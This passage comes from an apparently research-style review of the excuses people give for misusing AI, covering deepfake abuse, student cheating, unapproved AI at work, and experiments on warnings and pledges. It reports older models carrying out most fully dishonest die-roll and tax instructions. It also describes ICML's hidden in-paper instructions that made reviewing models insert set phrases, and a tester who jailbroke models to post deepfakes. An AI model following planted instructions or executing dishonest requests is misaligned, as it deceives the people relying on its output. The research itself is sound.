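The four motives that Flynn and her colleagues identified don't include the most obvious one, sexual gratification. Le and Döring collected 134 Reddit posts about specific cases of deepfake abuse, 30 of them by perpetrators, and read seven discussions closely. In five of the seven, the perpetrator's main motive was sexual gratification. People may be more willing to admit this anonymously to strangers online than to a researcher on a call. But many of the posts came from forums about pornography and relationships, where sexual motives are bound to be overrepresented, and Le and Döring didn't screen out invented stories.

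The Reddit posts and the three-country survey also differ on who the victims are. About 86 percent of the posts described female victims, but survey respondents more often said they had shared deepfakes of men (56 percent) than of women (41 percent). Pranks like Luca's might account for some of the difference, since few people would ask Reddit for advice about a stag party prank.

Some people make these images for pay. One man told Mink and colleagues that a client gave him a folder of pictures of someone's face, and he helped train a model to reproduce the face. He treated this as an ordinary business transaction and "never followed up" on what the client did with the model.

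Another of their participants, who tested AI systems professionally, gave an excuse that jailbreakers use. He posted sexual deepfakes of real people on social media and said he wanted the public to know that "the model is not as safe as imagined". But he wrote little or nothing about safety in his posts, and in most of them he did no more than name the model, so anyone who came across one would just have seen a sexual image of a real person.

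### Did the excuses come first?

Interviews are a poor way to find out how people excuse making sexual deepfakes. Flynn and her colleagues asked perpetrators whether they had considered their behavior harmful at the time, a question that would lead almost anyone to defend themselves. Some excuses clearly come after the fact. One woman on Reddit wrote that her partner first denied making deepfakes of women they knew, then admitted it and blamed a long-standing addiction to pornography.

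The MrDeepFakes discussions are better evidence in one respect, because members were talking to each other rather than to a researcher. Timmerman and colleagues did advertise paid interviews on the site, but only one person took part. The discussions show that people also make these excuses when no outsider is challenging them. A member who has argued that a video can't be violence already has an excuse if he makes another, though he may have been making them for years before he thought of it.

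Even on this site, which was devoted to sexual deepfakes, a vocal group of members said that making them without consent was unethical.

Of all the interviews, Deon's comes closest to showing that an excuse affected what people did. Some members of his group objected, the others answered that the woman was fair game, and the group carried on. If he remembered the order correctly, the excuse helped them override an objection that might have stopped them.

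Surveys link people's beliefs about deepfakes to their use of them, but can't show which came first. In *The Development and Validation of the Deepfake Myth Acceptance Scale (DMAS)*, belief in myths about deepfakes correlated moderately with having watched, shared or made them, and with intending to do so in future. Ross Hollett asked 213 heterosexual men in Australia how likely they would be to make sexual deepfakes in imagined situations. In Scimex's *Attitudes, not personality, may drive deepfake pornography creation*, he argues that attitudes are a promising target because they are easier to change than personality traits, but his survey measured only stated intentions.

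*Deepfake/Real Harms* reports three experiments, with 1,628 participants in total, on a ten-minute online lesson that challenges myths such as "it's harmless because it isn't real". The lesson weakened belief in the myths and partly reduced people's intentions to watch, share or make sexual deepfakes. This is some evidence that the beliefs contribute to the behavior. However, the lesson also tried to increase empathy for victims, which alone might have reduced these intentions, and people don't always act on their intentions.

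As with delinquency, excuses probably do more to keep people going than to get them started.

### Motives that arguments can't reach

Explaining the harm to someone who wants to cause it is pointless and may even encourage him. The same is true of a blackmailer, who depends on the victim's fear. In the three-country survey, at least 22 percent of creators and 26 percent of sharers had a motive of this kind. The totals would be 34 and 46 percent if nobody who wanted to ruin a reputation was also after money. Those higher figures are overestimates, because some people who make deepfakes for money are more like the man with the folder of faces. He didn't seem to want to hurt anyone, and might have turned the job down if he had thought about the person in the pictures. Another creator whom Mink and colleagues interviewed refused several such commissions.

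Anger also fades, so a delay of a few days might have stopped Jesse. He was surprised in retrospect at how far he had gone, and said he wouldn't normally behave that way. He wouldn't have learned anything new from an argument about harm.

Arguments also do little to help people who already condemn themselves. One man on Reddit had made deepfakes of a woman he liked after she rejected him. He said he hadn't kept or shared them, and felt so guilty that he had considered suicide. He needed help, and commenters encouraged him to learn from it and become a better person. Another man said he was addicted to making sexual deepfakes of his friends. If he was, correcting his beliefs wouldn't have been enough. He may have been making an excuse, but the commenters didn't challenge it, and many just asked which tool he used.

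## Do excuses predict banned AI use by students and employees?

Students and employees who use AI in banned ways are mainly breaking the rules of their university or employer, rather than an AI company's usage policy. They are much easier to survey than jailbreakers or people who make sexual deepfakes, so studies of students and employees provide the most direct statistical tests of neutralization theory in AI use. People who accept more excuses tend to report more banned AI use, or more willingness to try it, but it is much less clear that the excuses are the cause.

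### Students who cheat with AI

Stone (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed 733 undergraduates. Forty-one percent had used AI in explicitly banned ways, and 59 percent had used it in ambiguous ways. The students overestimated how much their peers cheated, and this overestimate predicted their own cheating. That may be partly because students who cheat assume that others do too.

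Eleven percent of Stone's students said they had been falsely accused. Some may have been guilty, but the rest have a real grievance against their university, and they could later use it as an excuse.

In *Cheating with ChatGPT and Techniques of Neutralization*, Hawdon, Costello and Reichelmann (2025) asked American undergraduates how much they agreed with excuses for cheating and for misbehaving online in general. Students who agreed more with either kind of excuse had cheated more often in the past year and were more likely to use AI to do it. The same was true of students whose friends broke rules. Students with a stronger sense of guilt cheated less, as neutralization theory predicts. Students with low self-control were more likely to use AI to cheat but did not cheat more often overall, perhaps because chatbots suit students who leave their work until the last minute.

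*Examining business students' intentions to misuse ChatGPT* (Goyal, Chauhan and Motiwalla, 2026) compared excuses with the fear of punishment in a survey of 413 business students in India who had already used ChatGPT for assignments. Every excuse measured was associated with a stronger intention to misuse ChatGPT. Students had weaker intentions if they expected severe punishment, felt certain they would be ashamed, or thought the misuse was morally wrong. Excuses had a greater overall effect than these deterrents. Men were more willing than women to make excuses and were harder to deter.

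Goyal and colleagues do not list the certainty of formal punishment among the effective deterrents, although criminologists usually find that certainty matters more than severity. Perhaps the students all thought their university was so unlikely to catch them that small differences in the risk didn't matter.

*Neutralization techniques and academic dishonesty among Italian university students*, by Flutti, Travaini and colleagues, reports the largest correlation. They surveyed 205 students and found a correlation of 0.63 between accepting excuses and cheating, so the two measures shared about 40 percent of their variation. The average in research on digital piracy was about 6 percent. Denial of responsibility had the highest correlation with cheating (0.57), and denial of injury had the lowest (0.37). But the researchers asked about cheating in general, such as copying in exams and inventing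 data, so their result is only indirect evidence about AI.

### Clear rules without enforcement

Theoharakis, Mylonopoulos and Papadopoulou (2025) found in *AI's learning paradox* that clear university rules weren't enough to prevent excuses. They surveyed 226 graduate business students in the United Kingdom between April and July 2024. The students were about 31 years old on average, and more than a third had full-time jobs. They answered questions about moral disengagement, in Bandura's sense, and about AI misconduct, which included hiding AI use, disguising AI text to avoid detection, and knowingly breaking university policy.

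Moral disengagement had a correlation of 0.59 with misconduct, but its standardized coefficient was only 0.19 after the researchers accounted for other influences. The coefficient for habit was twice as large, at 0.38. A student with a strong AI habit turns to a chatbot automatically when a deadline approaches, possibly without thinking about the rules.

The lower figure may not be the better one. If disengaged students happen to use AI a lot, adjusting for habit makes sense. But if their excuses led them to use AI more, and this use then became a habit, adjusting for it removes part of the effect the calculation should measure.

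Students rated the clarity of the rules 4.07 out of 5 on average, but enforcement only 2.94. Clarity alone didn't reliably weaken the link between disengagement and misconduct, but enforcement did. A rough calculation from the published coefficients puts the link at about 0.35 for students who rated enforcement one standard deviation below average, and at about zero for those who rated it one standard deviation above. Clear rules helped only when combined with enforcement. Theoharakis and colleagues found this combined effect in an unplanned follow-up test, so it needs confirming.

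This is plausible, because a clear rule removes only one excuse. A student who can't claim ignorance of the rule can still say that the assignment was pointless or that nobody checks. However, the researchers measured students' beliefs about enforcement, and students who have cheated without being caught have good reason to believe that enforcement is weak. Their cheating may have shaped that belief rather than the other way around.

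### What students say about their own essays

Interviews show how complicated these excuses can be. For *It's OK Because*, Kim, Toyama and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 undergraduates from 12 American universities who all used AI for writing assignments at least sometimes. The students also shared their chat logs, so the researchers could compare what the students said with what they had done.

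Kim and colleagues counted 23 different justifications. The most common was that the assignment was just busywork. Others were that AI text has no human author to steal from, that rewording it makes it your own, and that it's fine if it sounds like you. Several of these are opinions about what counts as writing something yourself. A student who sincerely believes that rewording a chatbot's essay makes it hers isn't making an excuse, because she doesn't think she has cheated.

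Some students were also confused about the facts. One thought a syllabus that allowed using AI to generate ideas also allowed copying the AI's text. Two others had pasted AI text into their essays without realizing it.

But some students knew they were breaking the rules. One said that if a teacher banned AI, "I'm still gonna do it, but I'm lying to them now". Another wanted to obey a teacher who had banned AI completely, but kept using it and was distressed about it. Neutralization theory doesn't easily explain students like these, who broke the rule while still feeling guilty. For them, the benefit of using AI may have outweighed the guilt.

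Fifteen of the 20 interviewees moved between justifications during the interview, sometimes contradicting themselves. The student who admitted lying also argued that her use was more ethical when she added her own ideas, when the class didn't matter to her, or when she intended to learn something. She may have thought of some of these arguments only because a researcher was asking. A questionnaire that records one answer at one moment would miss most of these shifts.

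### Excuses for breaking security rules at work

Researchers began studying employees' excuses long before chatbots were common. In *Neutralization*, Siponen and Vance (2010) studied violations of information security policies, a company's rules for protecting its computers and data. They later worked on the survey of software piracy among European graduate students.

The researchers first asked security experts in Finnish organizations which violations were most common, and 54 replied. They wrote three short scenarios. In one, a manager copies a customer database, including credit card numbers, to an unencrypted USB drive so he can work while traveling. His company forbids this, but he expects it to save the company time and money. Participants estimated the chance that they would do the same, and rated their agreement with statements that excused such violations.

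| Excuse | Example of a statement, paraphrased | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to higher loyalties | It's all right to break the policy to get a job done | 0.66 |
| Necessity | It's all right when you have a tight deadline | 0.57 |
| Metaphor of the ledger | My hard work makes up for an occasional violation | 0.55 |
| Denial of injury | It's OK if nobody gets hurt | 0.53 |
| Condemnation of the condemners | It's less wrong if the policy is unreasonable | 0.45 |
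| Denial of responsibility | It's OK if you aren't sure what the policy is | 0.34 |

Every excuse correlated more strongly with intention than any deterrent did. The correlation was −0.28 for expecting formal punishment, −0.30 for expecting to lose other people's respect or a promotion, and −0.26 for expecting to feel ashamed.

A manager in Pekka's position who uploaded the same database to an unapproved chatbot for analysis would risk the same customers' data for the same reason, and could make the same excuses.

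Punishment may matter more when it is severe. In *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues (2021) asked future auditors whether they would alter records to hide a security problem, an act that could end their careers. The threat of punishment played an important part in reducing their intention to do so, though some were still inclined to deny responsibility, for example by arguing that a supervisor had pressured them. The threat may matter less for minor AI violations, such as asking a chatbot to tidy up an email, because few employees risk their careers that way.

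### Unapproved AI at work

The best-known figures on rule-breaking with AI at work come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. The survey covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, 58 percent of whom intentionally used AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports from the same survey that 44 percent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing that they used it.

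These figures are hard to reconcile with another from the same survey. According to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, only 40 percent of respondents said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Some of the people who admitted violations may have broken a more general rule, such as a ban on sharing confidential data. The percentages may also refer to different groups, such as all workers and only AI users. Either way, many employees seem to have no specific AI rule to make excuses for breaking.

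Hiding AI use also isn't proof of guilt. One student Kim and colleagues interviewed was allowed to use AI if she attached her prompts, but she attached only the first few because she thought 25 screenshots would make a bad impression. Employees may similarly worry that their manager will think they are lazy or easy to replace.

Researchers are only starting to study why employees use unapproved AI. Huang (2026), in *Effects of Task Type and Organization Identification on Shadow AI Usage*, proposes that they often break the rules to benefit their employer, which would make the appeal to higher loyalties the natural excuse, but the paper reports only expected results. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate AI Inadequacy and Employee Shadow Generative AI Usage*, surveyed 340 full-time employees and found that inadequate AI tools or support at work had two opposing effects on unauthorized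 use, so providing better approved tools may not have a simple effect.

Some employees who claim necessity are telling the truth. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom secretly used generative AI at companies that banned it. One explained that they couldn't press a series of buttons to find a chat message during a meeting while everyone waited. On Siponen and Vance's questionnaire, this person would probably agree that a violation is all right when you have little other choice, and would get the same score as someone who had left a report until the last minute.

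### Why surveys may exaggerate the effect of excuses

In these surveys, the same person usually reports both the excuses and the behavior in one sitting. Some people are more willing than others to give embarrassing answers, and they will score higher on both. If this willingness accounted for a fifth of the variation in each score, the scores would correlate at 0.2 even if excuses were unrelated to cheating. That could explain a good part of a correlation of 0.6, but not all of it.

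Siponen and Vance tested for this problem, as did Theoharakis and colleagues. Both studies checked whether a single factor accounted for most of the variation in all the answers, and neither found that one did. But a bias can be serious without accounting for most of the variation. Siponen and Vance acknowledged that researchers increasingly dispute this test, so they ran two others as well.

Siponen and Vance also measured only stated intentions, as did Goyal and colleagues. Flutti and colleagues described their scale as measuring how often students cheated, but the answers ranged from "I would never do it" to "I would do it regularly". Hawdon and colleagues, Theoharakis and colleagues, and Stone asked about actual behavior, but they relied on self-reports.

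Surveys also can't show whether the excuses or the cheating came first. Flutti and colleagues predicted cheating from excuses, then excuses from cheating, using the same control variables. Both calculations gave a test statistic of 11.09, as they had to, because the mathematics is symmetrical. The second calculation therefore adds no information about the direction of the effect.

The most serious problem is that someone may agree with an excuse just because they approve of the act. Siponen and Vance asked participants whether it was all right to break a policy to get a job done, and whether they would do what Pekka did, which was to break a policy for that reason. Anyone who saw nothing wrong with Pekka's behavior would naturally say yes to both, so it is not surprising that this excuse had the highest correlation.

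*Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations* (Vance, Siponen and Straub, 2020) came closer to separating excuses from approval because it measured moral beliefs separately. The survey covered 615 employees of a multinational company in 48 countries. Moral beliefs had by far the largest coefficient, −0.47, so people who thought a violation was wrong were much less willing to commit it. The coefficient for excuses was 0.20. Neither formal punishment nor other people's disapproval had a reliable effect.

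Excuses still seem to matter when researchers account for moral beliefs, but much less than the beliefs do. Vance and colleagues also told some randomly chosen participants that the person in the scenario knew he was breaking the policy. This made no reliable difference to their willingness to do the same, which suggests that reminding employees a rule exists may not achieve much.

A better test of neutralization theory would check whether excuses matter most to people who think the act is wrong, as the theory predicts. Vance and colleagues treated moral beliefs and excuses as separate influences, so their result doesn't show whether that prediction holds.

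### Experiments on cheating through a machine

Randomized experiments that record behavior avoid several of these problems. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them.

In the first main study, 597 people earned one cent for each point reported across ten die rolls. Honest reporting would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. The researchers randomly assigned participants to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

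| Who reports the rolls | What the participant does | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specifies which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Chooses an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

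A second study let 801 people choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

People cheated most when they didn't have to tell the machine explicitly to lie. Someone who sets a dial to "maximize profit" can tell himself that he never asked the machine to misreport anything, which is close to denying responsibility. The first study randomly assigned people to use the dial, so the way they gave instructions evidently changed how they behaved.

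The dial's design may explain part of the drop. The dial had seven settings, and if only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, a person choosing at random would have been classed as honest about 14 percent of the time. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analyzed the size of the reported numbers instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

The experiments also don't prove that excuses caused the cheating. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern. Some people may have felt less responsible, while others may have assumed that any setting on the dial was acceptable because the researchers had offered it. And the stakes were a few cents, much less than a degree or a job.

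Most students and employees write instructions to a chatbot rather than use a dial, and the effects were smaller for written instructions. In a study with 390 people, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as when people had to specify exact rules. Participants didn't ask AI models to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans to. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants told AI models to declare 82.9 percent of their earnings on average, compared with 85.0 percent for human agents. Being able to give vague instructions therefore seems to increase cheating more than having a machine receive them.

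The bigger difference was in how often the agents complied. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the fully dishonest instructions, even though the researchers paid them to comply. The AI models carried out about 60 percent in the tax experiment and 95 percent in the die-roll experiment. These were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often. But even a model that refuses more often usually has no information about whether a student's instructor allows her to use it for an essay, whereas a friend might know the rule and refuse to help.

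## Can excuses be weakened by argument, social norms or pledges?

If excuses help people break rules, taking the excuses away should reduce violations. An employer, university or AI company could argue against the excuses, point out that most people follow the rule, or ask people to promise to follow it. Researchers have tried all three, mostly with rules unrelated to AI. After someone argues against an excuse, people often stop endorsing it on questionnaires, but it is much less clear that their behavior changes.

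### Training employees out of their excuses

*Can Individuals' Neutralization Techniques Be Overcome?* (Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance, 2020) tested a training session at an energy company's office in the United Arab Emirates. Most of the staff knew the company had a password policy but couldn't remember what it required. Many thought it was fine to use a child's or spouse's name as a password because it was easy to remember.

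Of the 98 employees, 87 attended a 90-minute session on the company's security rules. Everyone learned what makes a password strong, discussed their own habits in small groups, and learned a method for making up memorable passwords. Twenty-one people received only this training, while the other 66 also heard the trainer, who was one of the researchers, explain why eight common excuses for weak passwords were not acceptable.

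The researchers based the training on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their behavior conflicts with their beliefs and will change one or the other to relieve the discomfort. Under this theory, people may not change their behavior, since a better excuse would also relieve the discomfort.

Employees filled in the same questionnaire just before and just after the session. Those who heard the rebuttals agreed less with five of the eight excuses than those who didn't, and were more intent on using strong passwords. The table gives the researchers' recommended rebuttals for six of the excuses. The effect size is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers associated with the kind of session they attended. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

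| Excuse | Recommended rebuttal | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of injury | Show how fast someone can guess a weak password, and the damage that follows | 0.086 |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | Following security rules is part of the job | 0.062 |
| Necessity | A strong password that you can remember takes little time to make up | 0.057 |
| "Everyone does it" | If that were a good excuse, it would excuse anything | 0.053 |
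| Denial of responsibility | A professional should know the policy | 0.040 |
| Entitlement | You can choose any password you like, as long as it's hard to guess | 0.001 (not significant) |

The effect on intentions was 0.096. With about 80 people, the result for denial of responsibility would narrowly fail a standard two-sided test.

Some excuses may not have shifted because they were sincere or true. The claim that employees should be free to choose their own passwords is closer to a sincere objection than an excuse. Another excuse, that some colleagues used much simpler passwords, may have been true, in which case a lecture couldn't refute it. But the study was small, so it could have missed modest effects on these excuses too.

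Employees chose sessions that suited their schedules, so the groups weren't random, although they gave similar answers beforehand. A more serious problem is that the questionnaire asked people whether these excuses were acceptable right after a trainer had told them they weren't. The answers were anonymous, which helps, but some people may only have been repeating the lesson, and nobody checked their passwords.

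Three weeks later, 20 of the employees who had heard the rebuttals answered the questionnaire again, and they still agreed less with seven of the eight excuses than the group had before training. The researchers didn't follow up with anyone from the ordinary session, so the basic password lesson could have had the same lasting effect. The most conscientious employees may have been the most likely to reply.

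### Short written rebuttals

A company can show a message to millions of users, though it can't give each of them a 90-minute class. Barlow, Warkentin and colleagues (2018), in *Don’t Even Think About It!*, showed working adults security messages containing up to three kinds of statement: an explanation of why the policy mattered, a claim that other employees wouldn't break it, and an argument against an excuse. Participants then read about an employee who might break a rule, and said what they would do.

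Arguing against excuses strongly reduced people's intention to break the policy. Explaining the policy had a weak effect, and telling people that their colleagues would obey it had none. When the story suggested an excuse, only arguing against the excuse worked. This fits neutralization theory, which holds that people who make excuses already accept the rule.

An earlier experiment on password rules found that messages against excuses worked as well as messages about punishment. However, both experiments measured only what people said they intended to do, moments after reading the message, so neither can show whether the effect would last until their next real deadline.

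Rebutting excuses also doesn't help with people who aren't making them. In the Finnish thesis *Kriittinen analyysi neutralisoimisteorian soveltamisesta tietojärjestelmätieteessä*, Vestman (2020) examined how researchers apply neutralization theory to information security and concluded that employees don't necessarily use neutralization techniques to justify security breaches.

### Chatbots that talk to rule-breakers

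The best test of argument comes from Reddit, where researchers could see what people did afterward. For *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven forums. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the researchers invited 7,393 users to chat with a bot about their behavior. Each user had posted a comment that moderators removed and software rated as toxic, meaning rude or abusive enough to drive others away.

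Only 893 people (12 percent) agreed. The researchers randomly assigned 553 of them to a chatbot and left the rest alone as a comparison group. Participants were not paid. The typical conversation lasted three messages on each side.

In the first round, the bot quoted the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" Depending on the version, it then reasoned with the user, told stories about the harm of toxic comments, or explained the forum's rules and pointed out that most people never post such things. Many users made excuses. One said he was only toxic to people who were toxic themselves, which is a denial of the victim, and another cited the First Amendment. Users often found the bot condescending, especially when it told stories or talked about norms.

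For the second round, the researchers made the bot more casual. It asked what makes an online conversation productive, or whether the user had ever done anything online that he wasn't proud of. Hostility fell from 29 to 11 percent of conversations, and the share in which users reflected on their behavior rose from 12 to 34 percent. But the share of invited people who agreed to take part fell from 20 to 9 percent.

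Neither round changed behavior measurably. Over the next four weeks, users who had talked to a bot were about as toxic as the comparison group and about as likely to have another comment removed. The estimates are imprecise. They are consistent with the chance of another removal falling by as much as 13 percentage points in the first round or 8 in the second, or rising by about 8 in either. A small benefit is therefore possible, but not the large change that some of the conversations seemed to suggest.

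Some users gave up an excuse and still didn't change. One first said that the other person's remarks had been disgusting, then agreed that he had "said something I shouldn't have". People who reflected in this way improved no more than people who didn't. Foote and colleagues suggest that many already knew they were doing wrong but had trouble acting on that knowledge. People who post in anger may not think about their beliefs on civility first. Others felt no guilt, such as the user who enjoyed venting from "the safety of a keyboard".

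The bots also did worst with the people who most needed to change. Users with a more toxic history were more likely to have hostile conversations, and those who responded well may have rarely misbehaved anyway. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4. Today's models may be more persuasive, but they still couldn't persuade the 88 percent who didn't accept the invitation.

The complaints about condescension give AI companies reason to be careful about lecturing users. Psychologists use the term reactance for the resistance people feel when someone seems to be restricting their freedom. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that research on health messages has given inconsistent results about how reactance affects persuasion, so this research doesn't establish that bossy messages always backfire. But a refusal already restricts what the user can do, so a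 lecture from the chatbot right afterward is probably a poor way to persuade them.

### Showing people the rules and what others do

Displaying rules publicly has worked better. In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms*, Matias (2019) added a message stating the rules to the top of randomly chosen discussions on a Reddit science forum with 13 million subscribers. Across 2,190 discussions, the message increased the share of newcomers who followed the rules by about 8 percentage points. It also increased newcomers' participation by 70 percent on average, perhaps because people expected a more civil discussion.

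With so many more newcomers commenting, the total number of violations could still have risen. A 70 percent rise in participation combined with an 8 percentage point drop in the violation rate would reduce the total only if the original rate was below about 19 percent.

Unlike participants in the chatbot experiment, newcomers to the science forum may not have known the rules, and they had an audience that could see the same message. A person using a chatbot alone has no such audience, so displaying the usage policy beside the chat window would probably help people who had misunderstood it more than people who were making excuses.

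Another approach is to correct people's beliefs about how common a violation is. Stone found that students overestimate how much their classmates cheat with AI, so telling them the true figure should weaken the excuse that everyone does it. Universities have long tried this with drinking, by telling students that their classmates drink less than they think. *Social norms information for alcohol misuse in university and college students* (Foxcroft, Moreira and colleagues, 2015) reviewed around 70 trials and found that the effects were too small to be of practical use.

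Learning the true rate of cheating can also discourage students. Forty-one percent of Stone's students admitted banned use, so a university could truthfully announce that most students hadn't cheated. That might reassure a student who had guessed 70 percent, but one who had guessed 20 percent would learn that cheating was twice as common as he thought.

Authorities often publicize how many people are breaking a rule to show that the problem is serious, but they unintentionally lead people to conclude that breaking it is normal. Anti-piracy campaigns may have had this effect on music fans. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues tested the effect at a national park in Arizona where visitors were stealing petrified wood (*Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, 2006). They left marked pieces along the paths and varied the signs. About 8 percent of the pieces disappeared when a sign said that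 many past visitors had taken wood, compared with fewer than 2 percent when it asked people not to take any.

An AI company that announces it has banned millions of accounts may give the impression that violations are common. But the announcement also shows that the company enforces its rules, so the overall effect is hard to predict. The company could reduce the risk by reporting violators as a share of all users, if that share is small.

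### Promises to be honest

For several years, pledges seemed to be an easy way to reduce dishonesty. Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported in 2012 that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a statement of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. Their explanation was that signing first made people think about their morals before they had a chance to lie. Government agencies adopted the idea.

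In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), who included the original researchers, ran six more experiments with almost 5,800 people and found no benefit from signing first. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data in one of its experiments.

These failures concern where people sign a pledge, and signing one could still be better than signing none. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 British and American participants, who then played a game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Ten of the oaths increased honest payment by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no reliable effect. Participants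 took the oath just before a short online game, whereas a student usually signs an honor code months before writing an essay on which she might be tempted to break it.

### Reviewers who agreed not to use AI

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) provides a realistic example of people promising not to use AI. ICML gave each researcher who reviewed its submitted papers one of two rules. The strict rule banned language models, apart from incidental use in tools like spelling checkers. The looser rule let reviewers use language models to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. Authors could insist on the strict rule, and did so for 29 percent of papers.

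Nearly everyone under the ban had chosen it or said that either rule was fine, and the conference displayed a reminder on every paper they reviewed. Yet *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted in an anonymous survey to using a language model. Under the looser rule, 36.5 percent admitted at least one use that it prohibited.

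The true figures could well be higher. Fewer than one in ten of the people eligible for the survey completed it, and the researchers excluded reviewers whom the conference had already caught. When they ran samples of the reviews through Pangram, an AI-text detector, it classified only about half of those written under the ban as fully human. This doesn't prove that half of the reviewers broke their word, because such detectors make mistakes and a permitted grammar checker might have affected some results.

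The ban still increased the share of reviews classified as human-written by about 13 percentage points. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some of the reviewers who would accept either rule to the ban or the looser rule. Pangram classified 48.2 percent of reviews as human-written among those assigned to the ban, compared with 35.4 percent among those assigned to the looser rule. Because every reviewer saw reminders and nobody was randomly excused from agreeing to the rule, the experiment can't show whether the promise or the reminders contributed anything.

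People may be more likely to follow a rule they believe in than one they have only agreed to. Pangram classified 59 percent of reviews by people who preferred the ban as human-written, compared with 47 percent of reviews by people who had said either rule was fine and were then given the ban. Both groups had accepted the same terms. But people who prefer a ban may have less use for AI, and the margins of error overlap slightly.

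Reviewers who broke the rules often blamed their workload or were unsure where to draw the line. Blaming workload is a claim of necessity, which may be partly true because submissions had nearly quadrupled in three years. Uncertainty is a poor defense under a complete ban but a reasonable one under the looser rule, which let reviewers ask a model about a paper's mathematics, though not ask it for a summary.

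Reviewers could also argue that they did no harm. The experiment gives them some support, because papers got almost the same scores and acceptance rates under both rules. But it compared the two rules, not reviews written with and without AI, and many reviewers under each rule used AI. Some authors also didn't want anyone to feed their unpublished work to a language model, and scores don't measure that objection. A reviewer who did so broke an agreement with them, even if he gave the paper the score it deserved.

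The conference caught some violators by adding instructions to the papers, invisible to human readers, that told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the ban. The organizers rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers, who had to review in order to submit their own work.

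Agarwal and colleagues thought the trap would catch only the most careless cases, especially since the method was public for almost the whole review period. It flagged about 1.5 percent of reviews under the ban and 2.9 percent under the looser rule, where being flagged carried no penalty. Some of those caught wrote to the organizers to accept responsibility, which suggests they had agreed with the rule they broke. But they wrote after losing their papers, and other violators had no such reason to confess.

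### Answering "it's only text, nobody is hurt"

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a string of insults to send to his former girlfriend, and gets a refusal. He objects that it's only text and nobody is hurt. Based on these experiments, a reply might be:

"It can hurt her once she reads it. How do you think she'd take it? If you want to tell her why you're angry, I can help you write that without the insults."

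The first sentence answers the excuse directly, as the rebuttals did in the experiments by Barlow and colleagues. The question prompts him to think about her without telling him what sort of person he is. The offer gives him an easier way to do something legitimate, much as the password trainer taught employees a quick way to make up a strong password. The reply also leaves out how many other users ask for insults. Nobody has tested this message, and the Reddit results suggest that he might agree with it and still send the insults.

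The reply would be false for some users. A novelist writing a cruel letter from one character to another has no real recipient, and neither does someone who wants to laugh at the insults and delete them. If the company has another reason for refusing these users, it should give that reason. A woman copying out abusive messages she received so she can report them to the police would find the reply insulting as well as wrong.

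The reply would also miss the point if the text were malware or instructions for fraud, because the harm comes from what someone does with the text, and the victim may never read it. A better reply would describe what the text makes possible without adding details that would help someone do it.

If the man wants to hurt her, explaining the harm won't deter him, just as it wouldn't deter someone who makes deepfakes for revenge. The offer to help him write something else might still be useful once he has calmed down.

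## Do warnings and added effort stop people in the moment?

The man with the insults might stop because a chatbot persuades him, or because carrying on has become a nuisance. A provider can show a warning just as someone is about to break a rule, or add friction, meaning extra effort, delay or identification before the act. Neither measure requires anyone to give up an excuse first. In a randomized experiment with online workers, a direct request and a minor obstacle together prevented about two fifths of unwanted AI use.

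### Asking workers not to use AI, or making it awkward

Crowd workers do small online tasks for pay, often for researchers studying how people write or think without help. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers on a summarizing task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, then tested ways to prevent this on Prolific, a similar site for research studies.

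Researchers paid 720 people to summarize the abstract of a medical paper and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Some groups got no instruction about AI, some got a hint that the summary should be "in your own words", and some got a direct request not to use AI. Some groups also saw the abstract as an image, so that they couldn't copy the text, or worked on a page that disabled copying and pasting. The table gives the estimated share of AI-written summaries in each group.

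| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Hint | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

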